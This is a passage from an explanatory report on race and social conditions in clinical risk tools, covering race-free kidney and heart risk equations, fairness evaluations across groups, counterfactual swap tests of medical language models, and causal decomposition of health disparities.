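The designers of this race term treated a difference in creatinine as a biological property of Black people and did not mean the term to represent social conditions. As a result, Black patients, a group at high risk, received care later. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to have kidney failure.

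In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that uses creatinine, age and sex but not race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant lists, made the equation compulsory for transplant decisions in July 2022. Other parts of medicine have been slower to adopt it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in June 2026 kidney and pharmacy organisations were still calling for its use in medication decisions. In October 2026, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) described adoption across health systems as uneven.

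### Restoring lost waiting time

A new equation alone could not help Black patients who had already joined the waiting list late, so from January 2023 the OPTN required transplant centres to search those patients' old blood tests. If a past test gave an eGFR of 20 or below without the race term but above 20 with it, the centre could apply to backdate the patient's waiting time to the date of that test.

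Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in 181,314 transplant candidates, 56,344 of them Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, or 51,061 years in total. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy, allowing for existing trends. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

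Rates then declined by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings a month. They fell equally fast for Black candidates and for everyone else, so the decline is not evidence that the benefit to Black candidates was wearing off. Extra waiting time did not guarantee a quick transplant. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 7,484 of the candidates who gained time had received a kidney by June 2025.

Many Black candidates gained no waiting time. Some had no earlier tests because they had learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested elsewhere, and their transplant centre could not find the results. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients gained waiting time. Of the rest, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

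A remedy that relies on old blood tests is likely to miss people who had little access to care. Obayemi and colleagues found no significant differences in insurance, education or area deprivation between patients who gained time and those who did not, but a sample of 274 is too small to rule them out. The study also doesn't cover people who never reached the waiting list. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that financial and social barriers still keep many patients off it, even when their eGFR makes them eligible.

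### Heart risk with and without race

Doctors use risk calculators to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks and strokes. From 2013, US doctors relied on the pooled cohort equations, which have separate versions for Black and White patients. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which has separate versions for men and women but does not use race.

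PREVENT's basic inputs are age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, kidney function and certain medications. Doctors can add a measure of blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and the Social Deprivation Index for the patient's zip code. The index combines seven area measures: poverty, education, employment, home ownership, overcrowding, single-parent families and access to a car (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*).

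British designers, by contrast, included an area measure of deprivation in the cardiovascular risk calculator QRISK, first released in 2007. QRISK2 added patients' self-identified ethnicity a year later, and the current version, QRISK3, uses both. *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* compares several such calculators.

| Calculator | Race or ethnicity | Area deprivation |
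|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations (US) | Yes | No |
| PREVENT (US) | No | Optional |
| ASSIGN (Scotland) | No | Yes |
| QRISK3 (UK) | Yes | Yes |
| PREDICT (New Zealand) | Yes | Yes |

The Australian review counted including both ethnicity and deprivation as a strength. PREVENT's developers left race out because they saw racial differences in heart disease as the result of social conditions and were concerned that including race in an algorithm could perpetuate racism. These positions can rest on the same view of what causes disease, because someone who thinks the causes are entirely social may still want an ethnicity term if the deprivation index measures those causes badly.

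An area index gives neighbours the same score even when their circumstances differ. An ethnicity term can capture some of what the index misses, including discrimination that affects people in well-off areas, but it gives everyone in an ethnic group the same adjustment, whatever their own circumstances.

Replacing race with data on each person's social circumstances might avoid this problem, but there is little evidence that it does. Downie and colleagues tested PREVENT on 1,998 adults in Baltimore, 56% of whom were Black. It ranked people by their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease better than the pooled cohort equations did (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.71). Of poverty, education, home ownership and employment, only unemployment was still strongly associated with these deaths among people with the same PREVENT score, and adding it did not significantly improve the ranking.

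The study included only 55 cardiovascular deaths, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. About half of the unemployed participants gave disability or poor health as the reason, so some of the association between unemployment and death probably reflects existing illness.

### Who gains and loses eligibility for statins

*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied both US calculators to 50,123 primary-care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The average estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke fell from 7.5% under the old equations to 3.6% under PREVENT. Among the 36,430 patients not already taking statins, the number above the usual treatment threshold of 7.5% fell by 78%, from 9,541 to 2,079. The drop was 81% for Black patients.

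Some cardiologists proposed a lower threshold to offset this loss. At a 3% threshold, overall eligibility for treatment would be 27.5% higher than under the old equations. But it would rise by 32.7% for White patients and fall by 4.7% for Black patients, widening the gap between these groups.

Almost all of these PREVENT scores included the deprivation index. Adding the index lowered the average score for non-Black patients but not for Black patients, so it offset only part of the drop in Black patients' scores relative to other patients' scores. Under the old equations, the average predicted risk was 8.5% for Black patients and 7.5% for White patients. Under PREVENT, the averages were 3.8% and 3.6%.

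These figures don't isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and different inputs. They also don't show which scores were accurate, since the researchers did not follow the patients to see who became ill. The old equations overestimated risk, so some people who lost eligibility may have had little to gain from a statin. But Wright and colleagues cite a test in another group of patients in which PREVENT underestimated risk for White, Black and Hispanic people. They add that eligible Black patients are already less likely than eligible White patients to take statins.

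Larger studies suggest that PREVENT is an improvement overall. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary-care patients and found that PREVENT outperformed the old equations in every racial and ethnic group they examined. Its errors still vary between groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* compares predicted and observed risk using a ratio that equals 1 when they match. The ratio was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the errors were in opposite directions. Within the Asian group, it ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian patients to 1.39 for Korean patients, so a single "Asian" term would correct some of these patients' scores too much and others too little.

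US heart organisations adopted PREVENT for statin decisions in a March 2026 guideline, with a threshold of about 5%. The guideline also extended eligibility in other ways, for example to many people with chronic kidney disease. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey of 2,747 adults to estimate that the guideline raised eligibility from 39.8% to 54.3%, or by 11.2 million people.

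Black adults made up 8.9% of those who gained eligibility under the new guideline and 16.3% of those who lost it. Combined with the study's other figures, these shares imply that the number of eligible people rose by about 23% among Black adults and 42% among White adults, which suggests that the guideline benefits White adults more. These estimates are rough because only 80 people in the sample lost eligibility. The survey also had no deprivation index.

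### Correcting for data of unequal quality

Including race can also improve a model when another input is less reliable for some groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) makes this case using family history of colorectal cancer. A family history normally raises a person's risk. But some patients do not know their relatives' diagnoses, and some clinicians do not ask, so a record of "no family history" is less reassuring.

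The team studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% vs. 4.4%). But a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%).

The researchers built one model without race and another with two additional terms:

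`log-odds of cancer = a + b × family history + c × Black + d × (family history × Black) + other inputs`

The odds are the chance of getting cancer divided by the chance of not getting it. Each coefficient converts to a number that multiplies these odds. For White participants, a reported family history multiplied the odds by 1.80. The last race term multiplied that effect by 0.564 for Black participants, which gives 1.80 × 0.564 = 1.02, so a reported family history barely changed their predicted risk. Among people who reported no family history, being Black multiplied the odds by 1.38.

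The model without race gave Black participants scores that were too low and White participants scores that were too high. Adding race reduced both errors. It also raised Black participants' share of the higher-scoring half from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more Black people access to screening. But ranking barely improved, with the AUROC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Unreported family history is unlikely to explain the whole result. Suppose a true family history raises the risk by 80% in everyone, and a share q of Black participants who reported none actually have one. If White participants' answers are accurate, q must satisfy 1 + 0.8q = 1.38, so q would have to be nearly half, which is implausibly high. Much of the 1.38 must come from other causes, and Zink and colleagues mention screening, access to care and the environment. The race terms therefore corrected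 for a weak input and also stood in for conditions that the model left out.

The results held when Zink and colleagues added education, household income and insurance to the model. This suggests that a few questions about social circumstances would not make race redundant in this case. Better family histories might help more, and the team says that adjusting for flawed data should not replace efforts to improve the data.

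### Treating social disadvantage as biology

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warn that adjusting clinical tools for race may direct more attention or resources to White patients. Their warning fits the kidney equation well, but not Zink and colleagues' model, in which the race terms would send more Black patients for screening. Even when a race term brings Black patients more help, critics also worry that a doctor who sees a higher risk for them may assume the difference is genetic and stop looking for a cause that someone could change.

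A model with a race term can also keep predicting the effects of a disadvantage that has ended. Suppose group B in the two-group example gets the same housing as group A, and its rate of illness falls from 32% to 24%. A model with housing as its input lowers the scores of the people who moved as soon as staff update their records. A model with group as its only input still gives everyone in B a score of 32% until someone retrains it. If an insurer used that score to set prices, people in B would still pay prices based on the group's old housing conditions.

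Removing race doesn't solve this problem if the model also leaves out social conditions, because it then underestimates the risk of people disadvantaged by those conditions. In principle, a deprivation index is a better input than race because it measures conditions a government can change. But it needs regular updates and can stigmatise a neighbourhood, just as a race term can stigmatise a group.

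Whether it is safe to include race also depends on the label. If doctors miss enough illness among badly housed patients, group B looks healthier than group A in the records, so adding group membership as an input would lower B's scores. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustments may not help when the label is biased. A builder who trusts the label can compare the model with and without race, including which patients cross the treatment threshold in each version.

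KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of US medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. However, a brief from the California Health Care Foundation says that many lesser-known ones remain in records software, laboratory reference ranges and departmental protocols. Nobody keeps a consistent inventory of them, so a hospital may use a race term without knowing it.

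### US rules in late 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the US health department applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that hospitals and other organisations under the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI or similar tools. The rule does not ban race as an input. The law does not list income, education or housing, so it covers harm to poor patients only when that harm amounts to discrimination on a listed ground.

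In October 2025, a federal court cancelled parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions. The section on decision support tools is not among them, and the rest of the rule remains in force, according to the notice.

The federal office for health information technology issued a separate disclosure rule, HTI-1, as part of a certification programme for records software (ONC, 2024). Developers who supply predictive tools with certified software must disclose details called "source attributes", including whether a tool uses race, ethnicity or social determinants of health as inputs. The rule reaches most of US medicine, since certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, by the health department's estimate (HHS, 2023).

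The government has proposed to drop this requirement. Its HTI-5 proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. The revisions would entirely remove what ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls AI "model card" requirements, which cover the source attributes. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the reasons for the change are a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The disclosure requirements would end on the day the government publishes a final rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026, so the existing requirements were still in force then.

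If the change takes effect, hospitals will still have to look for discrimination in their tools, but software developers will no longer have to tell them which tools use race or social data. Hospitals could demand that information when they buy software, and Runquist provides sample contract clauses for doing so. Runquist also provides criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as an input.

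## Comparing the model's performance across groups

After training a model, builders usually do a subgroup evaluation, measuring its performance separately for each group and comparing the results. A model that gives everyone the right score can still perform very differently in two groups if people in those groups live in different conditions. A large difference therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is unfair, although many people take it as a sign that it is.

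### Unequal error rates in a correct model

In the two-group example, the housing model's scores (20% for stable housing and 40% for unstable housing) are correct in both groups. With the usual cut-off of 30%, the hospital gets these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future cases selected | 80 of 240 (33%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |
| Non-cases wrongly selected | 120 of 760 (16%) | 360 of 680 (53%) |
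| Selected people who fall ill | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Average squared error of the scores | 0.176 | 0.208 |

A critic could use these figures to argue that the model is unfair to either group. It misses two-thirds of future cases in A, while in B it gives more than half of the people who stay well a place they turn out not to need. Housing explains the whole pattern. In A, 160 of the 240 people who fall ill have stable housing, and the model cannot distinguish them from the 640 people with stable housing who stay healthy. In B, only 80 of the 320 who fall ill have stable housing.

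Suppose the hospital insisted on catching 75% of cases in A as well. To find the 100 extra cases, it would have to offer places to about 500 people in A with stable housing and a 20% risk. It would still refuse all 400 people in B with the same housing and risk. The share of non-cases wrongly selected in A would rise to 68%, so the model would still fail equalised odds.

The 160 people in group A who fall ill without a place are still badly served. The hospital can reach them only by adding places or by giving the model inputs that can identify them.

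### Four ways in which groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise this point. They consider the best possible model, which predicts for each person the true risk among people with the same inputs, so its errors can't come from too little data or a weak learning algorithm. They then work out which fairness tests this model passes under different causal diagrams.

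In some diagrams the inputs affect the outcome, as housing affects later illness. In others the outcome affects the inputs, as a disease affects a blood test. Groups can differ in two basic ways under each arrangement:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same risk. "Covariate" is another word for an input. The housing model is an example.
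- **Outcome shift:** the groups have similar inputs, but people with the same inputs have different risks, because an unrecorded cause differs between the groups.
- **Label shift:** a disease is more common in one group but produces the same signs in both.
- **Presentation shift:** a disease is equally common in both groups but produces different signs.

Pfohl and colleagues connect group to the other variables with double-headed arrows, and therefore their diagrams do not treat group as a cause. Their conclusions would also hold if group affected housing, so an auditor can use them without deciding whether housing is a confounder or a mediator.

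The next table covers two tests, equal risk at equal scores and equalised odds at every possible cut-off. A model passes the first if people with the same score fall ill at the same rate in every group. For the best possible model, this is the same as calibration within groups.

| Setting | Equal risk at equal scores, group not an input | Equal risk at equal scores, group an input | Equalised odds, group not an input | Equalised odds, group an input |
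|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Passes | Passes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | Not guaranteed | Passes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | Not guaranteed | Passes | Passes | Not guaranteed |
| Presentation shift | Not guaranteed | Passes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Label shift is the only setting that guarantees equalised odds, and only if the model does not use group as an input. Suppose that 24% of group A and 32% of group B have a disease, and that a blood test is positive for 80% of people with it and 10% of people without it. A model that uses only the test gives everyone who tests positive a score of 76%. Among these people, 72% in A and 79% in B have the disease, so the model is not calibrated within groups. But if the hospital selects everyone who tests positive, it catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of non-cases in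 both groups.

Adding group as an input corrects the scores to 72% and 79%. With a cut-off of 75%, the hospital would then select only those in B among people with positive tests, and the selection would violate equalised odds.

In all of these settings, even the best possible model may perform better on average for some groups than for others. A difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model is faulty until the auditor knows how the groups differ.

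### Missing social causes and calibration

Outcome shift is a particular concern when records leave out social conditions. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example knows each patient's age but has no housing data. Suppose also that ages are similar in both groups and unrelated to illness. The best possible model then gives the same scores as the earlier model with no inputs, so it is not calibrated within groups. Data from more patients or a better algorithm would not help, because age contains no information about housing.

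Adding group membership as an input restores calibration, but it recreates the earlier group model and all its faults. Group membership carries information about how common the missing cause is in each group, but not about which people it affects.

A builder may have included group membership in a model without intending to. Pfohl and colleagues show that if people in different groups rarely have the same input values, the inputs together reveal group membership. The model then behaves as if group were an input, and removing race from its data would change little.

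### Comparing a group with similar people

To find out why performance differs, Pfohl and colleagues propose what they call controlled evaluation. It reweights the whole population to resemble one group on a chosen variable, then compares the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in that group:

1. Choose a control variable V, such as housing.
2. Give each person a weight equal to the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to group g.
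3. Calculate the model's average performance in the whole population using these weights.
4. Subtract the result from the model's actual average performance in group g.

In symbols, with m as the measure of performance, s as the score and Y as the outcome:

`w = P(G = g | V)`

`M_g = sum of w × m(s, Y) ÷ sum of w, over the whole population`

`T_g = average of m(s, Y) in group g − M_g`

If T is zero, differences in V can explain the group's unusual performance. If T is clearly above or below zero, something else also differs.

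In the two-group example, 800 of the 1,200 people with stable housing are in A, so each of the 1,200 gets a weight of 2/3. Of the 800 people with unstable housing, 200 are in A, so each of the 800 gets a weight of 1/4. The reweighted population has the same mix of housing as A. The squared error is 0.16 for people with stable housing and 0.24 for people with unstable housing, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.176. This equals the error in group A, so T is zero. The same calculation for B gives 0.208, and T is again zero.

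T changes to about −0.008 for A and +0.008 for B in the earlier variation where poor treatment makes well-housed people in B sicker than well-housed people in A. Housing no longer explains the whole difference in performance, so the auditor knows to look for another cause, although the test can't identify it.

The right control variable depends on the causal setting. Controlling for the inputs explains performance differences under covariate shift. Controlling for the outcome explains them under label shift, but only if the model does not use group as an input. Controlling for the score tests whether people with equal scores have equal risk, so the best possible model with group as an input always passes this test. These comparisons concern gaps in a model's performance, and decomposing a gap in health itself requires other methods.

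### Results on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first checked their theory on simulated data, where they knew the causal structure. For each setting, they generated data for 70,000 people, using 50,000 to train models and the rest to test them. The results generally matched the theory. Adding group membership to the models improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the inputs already revealed it. Controlling for the inputs removed the performance differences between groups only in those two cases.

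Adding group membership to the models did not improve every measure. The models often identified a larger share of cases but wrongly flagged more non-cases, or the reverse. An auditor who looked at only one of these measures could mistake this trade-off for an overall gain or loss.

The researchers then used US Census Bureau survey records for California. One set of models predicted whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among White people. Another set predicted public health insurance coverage for about 729,000 people aged 65 or under with incomes below $30,000. In this sample, 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

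For income, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly, and inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the differences in performance. For public insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the inputs generally did not explain the differences. This suggests that something outside the recorded inputs affects who has public insurance and varies between groups. It might be knowledge of the programmes or help with applying, for example, but the survey data can't show what it is.

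Pfohl and colleagues combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people into one group of 8,910 for the income task. People in this group had a different rate of high income from others with the same scores. Training a separate model for each group fixed this, but adding group as an input to the shared model did not. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group badly because the group was so small.

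### When a controlled evaluation misleads

A bad model can still have a T of zero. Suppose someone reverses the housing model's scores, giving 40% to people with stable housing and 20% to people with unstable housing. The model now directs help away from everyone at high risk. But it makes the same errors for people with the same housing in both groups, so T is zero whether the auditor controls for housing or for the score. The auditor would find the fault only by checking whether the scores match the actual rates of illness.

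The group model passes when the auditor controls for the score, because it gives each of its two scores to only one group. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend controlled evaluation alongside ordinary subgroup evaluation, but warn that it can't always distinguish a poor fit from a real difference between groups.

Selection bias is harder to deal with because the data needed to detect it are missing. In the earlier example of insured and uninsured people, a model trained on the hospital's data with insurance as an input would give scores of 20% and 67%, although the true rate in the community is 10% in both groups. The model would greatly overestimate the community's risk even though it was perfectly calibrated for each group in the hospital's records.

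Whether a model survives selection depends on what determines who enters the data:

| Entry into the data depends on | Best possible model with group as an input, applied to the full population |
|---|---|
| Inputs, group or both | Scores remain correct |
| Outcome only | Scores are wrong, but people with equal scores still have equal risk in every group |
| Outcome together with inputs or group | Neither property is guaranteed |

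The insurance example belongs in the last row, because both illness and insurance affected who went to hospital. To choose a row, an auditor needs outside knowledge about who is missing and why.

These methods also assume that the recorded outcome is correct and that accurate predictions serve every group's interests. If the recorded outcome is wrong, a biased model can appear fair. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model, so even an accurate model can do harm.

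### Swap tests on language models

Hospitals are beginning to use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to help make decisions about patients. Auditors can test these models more directly by resubmitting a patient's description with one social detail changed. The clinical facts stay the same, so differences between real groups of patients cannot explain a change in the answer.

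Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a large test of this kind by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals*. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income.

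*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often directed patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment when the patients were described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental-health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes in more detail in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They asked ten models to rate the urgency of 352 real emergency visits by children on a five-level scale, then asked again after adding one phrase about the child's circumstances, such as insurance or housing. They instructed the models to ignore such details. The table shows how four phrases changed the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

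| Added phrase | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |

The two housing phrases changed almost the same share of answers but in opposite directions, so an auditor who only counted changes would have missed the difference. Even "stable housing" changed many answers, perhaps because any added detail affects the model's answers. Comparing the two phrases with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either with the original case.

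Phrases about income, insurance, neighbourhood and housing changed 17% of this model's answers on average. After Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of it further on triage cases, the phrases changed only 5%. This version still responded to relevant added text, raising the urgency in every case when the added phrase said that the child was having a seizure. GPT-OSS-120B changed 57% of its answers even though it is a much larger model, so size alone did not prevent the changes.

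Swap tests can also find a problem that comparisons of accuracy miss. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, changed only the stated race in 120 real emergency cases. Depending on the model, this changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. When the level changed, the Black patient usually got the more urgent rating. In one model, this happened in 99 readings, while the White patient got the more urgent rating in 11. Yet each model was about equally accurate for Black and White patients when judged against the ratings in the hospital's records.

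### Random variation between answers

Many language models answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some changes in a swap test are due to chance. In one test in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs when the prompts were identical and in 19.3% when the patient's race or sex differed. An auditor who saw only the 19.3% figure might conclude that the model was highly biased.

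Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on invented pain cases, stating race and sex in some prompts and implying them through names in others. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 1,386 comparisons. Differences in estimated pain were tiny, but the opioid results were less precise and do not rule out modest bias.

Young and Matthews did not test income or housing, so their finding does not contradict the studies of those factors. Some of the effects in those studies are also far too large to be random variation. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* describes a test of OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. OpenEvidence recommended mental-health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about patients described as unhoused, compared with 9% when the case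 gave no social label. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent.

### Why swap tests detect only the effect of the stated words

A swap test measures a model's response to particular words, so other words for the same group can produce a different result. In one of Young and Matthews's tests, a small difference between White men and other patients appeared with the name Greg Baker but nearly vanished with Todd Walsh, the other name they had chosen for White men.

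Real records contain many signals that a label swap leaves out. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models infer a user's ethnicity from their writing style and apply different standards when advising them to seek medical help. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), stigmatising language in clinical notes made all nine models tested recommend less intensive care. So a doctor's disparaging description of a patient may push a model towards less care even if the word "homeless" pushes it towards more.

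Housing also affects parts of the record that the auditor leaves unchanged. A homeless patient may have fewer blood tests, missed appointments and undiagnosed illnesses. Adding "homeless" to a well-housed patient's record creates none of these gaps, so a model can pass the swap test and still underestimate the risk of homeless patients. This is an example of Kohler-Hausmann's objection that two files differing in one word do not describe people who are otherwise the same.

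A model can be right to change its answer in a swap test. The housing model doubles a patient's score when housing changes from stable to unstable, which is right because the risk doubles. The model with no inputs passes every swap test but is useless. In emergency triage, the case is stronger that housing should make no difference when the symptoms are the same. In mental-health screening, an auditor would need evidence about patients' actual needs to decide whether a higher rate for homeless people is bias or good care.

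## Splitting a health disparity into causal parts

An analyst can begin to explain why one group is sicker than another by estimating how much of the gap in health would remain if both groups had the same housing, income or medical treatment. Comparing a model's performance across groups doesn't explain why their health differs.

### Giving both groups the same housing

In the original two-group example, people with the same housing had the same risk, so housing accounted for the whole gap. Suppose instead that people in group B have a risk 5 percentage points higher than people in group A with the same housing, perhaps because group B gets worse medical care.

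| | Stable housing | Unstable housing | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 of 800 fall ill (20%) | 80 of 200 fall ill (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Group B | 100 of 400 fall ill (25%) | 270 of 600 fall ill (45%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) |

The gap is now 13 points. To find out how much of it equal housing would remove, the analyst imagines group B with group A's housing but keeps B's own risk at each level of housing:

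`B's rate with A's housing = 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%`

The gap would shrink from 13 points to 5, so equal housing would remove 8 points.

Economists have used a similar calculation, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps since the 1970s. They would call the 8 points the "explained" part of the gap and the 5 points the "unexplained" part, which they usually attribute to discrimination. Both labels can mislead. The unexplained part includes the effects of everything the analyst did not record, such as savings or air pollution. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) point out in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* that the explained part may also differ from the reduction a policy could achieve, as in the earlier diagram where illness caused people to lose their homes.

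### Jackson and VanderWeele's decomposition

Jackson and VanderWeele present a general form of the housing calculation:

`B's rate after the change = sum over x of P(Y = 1 | G = B, x, c) × P(x | G = A, c)`

Here x is a level of the social condition, such as stable housing, and c is the set of characteristics the analyst holds fixed, such as age and sex. The remaining gap is this rate minus A's actual rate, and the reduction is B's actual rate minus this rate.

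The calculation predicts the effect of a real change only under certain assumptions. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, state them formally. In the housing example, the main ones are:

- **No unmeasured confounding:** within group B, people with stable housing and people with unstable housing do not differ in unrecorded ways that affect their health.
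- **Overlap:** group B already includes people at every level of housing that the change would create, so the analyst can see how often they fall ill.
- **Consistency:** stable housing has the same effect on people who get it through the change as on people who already had it.

Social conditions often affect one another, which complicates the question. Jackson and VanderWeele studied Black and White men in a US survey that began in 1979, when the men were 14 to 22 years old. The data covered childhood circumstances (mother's schooling, household income and poverty) and scores on an armed forces aptitude test, which they used as a proxy for education. By their early forties, the Black men earned about a third less per hour than the White men and reported worse physical health. The table gives the estimated effect of making childhood circumstances, test scores or both equal.

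| What both groups would share | Wage gap removed | Health gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 26% | 75% |
| Test scores | 66% | 85% |
| Both | 74% | 137% |

A figure above 100% means the gap would reverse. The health figures are imprecise because the original gap was only 0.14 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure education. When Jackson and VanderWeele replaced test scores with years of schooling, equalizing education removed only 27% of the wage gap and 16% of the health gap.

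The reductions from childhood circumstances and test scores do not add up, because part of the effect of childhood runs through test scores. Making test scores equal would block that part and leave the rest:

`remaining gap = gap with both conditions equal + (share of childhood's effect that bypasses test scores × reduction from equal childhoods)`

The original gap in the study was 0.41 in log wages. With only childhood circumstances equal, it fell by 0.11, to 0.30. It fell to 0.14 with only test scores equal and to 0.11 with both equal. Equalizing childhood circumstances as well as test scores therefore reduced the gap by a further 0.03, which implies that roughly a quarter of childhood's effect on wages did not operate through test scores.

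### Why comparing people with similar childhoods can miss the effect

Many studies use mediation analysis, which estimates what would happen if test scores were equal only between Black and White men with similar childhoods. Jackson and VanderWeele object that this would raise the scores of Black children from poor families only to the level of White children from poor families, whose scores are also low. The part of the test-score gap that comes from unequal childhoods would remain.

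The two-group example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 200 people in A and 700 in B grew up poor, and that in both groups 84% of them now have unstable housing, compared with 4% of everyone else. The totals are the same as before, with 200 people in unstable housing in A and 600 in B. Among people with similar childhoods, the two groups already have the same rate of unstable housing, so a mediation analysis would find that equalizing housing removes none of the gap. But giving group B as a whole the same rate as group A would remove 8 points.

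Both results are valid because they answer different questions. A housing department that wants to know what it could achieve needs the second. The analyst still has to adjust for childhood poverty when estimating the effect of housing, since poverty might harm health in other ways.

Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that their measures of childhood left out relevant conditions, such as parents' occupations. Their simpler regression formulas also fail if an early condition affects a later confounder. For example, childhood poverty might cause an illness that lowers both test scores and adult wages. Their more general formulas can handle such cases but still require data on the illness.

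### Deciding which differences count as unfair

An analyst has to define a disparity before splitting it. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a variable "allowable" if differences due to it are fair and the analyst should adjust for them. In his example of patients with high blood pressure, Black patients in the US are typically younger than White patients, and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages. A comparison that ignores age therefore understates the racial disparity.

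Jackson also separates the variables that define the gap in health from those that should guide treatment. In his example, he suggests these choices:

| Variable | Adjust for it when measuring the health gap? | Let it influence treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes and current blood pressure | No | Yes |
| Education and insurance | No | No |

A doctor should consider diabetes when choosing a treatment. But if Black patients have more diabetes because they had worse access to care, adjusting the health disparity for diabetes would hide part of the injustice. Education and insurance should not be used to define the disparity or influence treatment, but the analyst still needs them to control for confounding. Standard mediation methods adjust for all these variables in the same way. They can make the disparity look too small, and the hypothetical intervention they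 model still lets insurance influence treatment.

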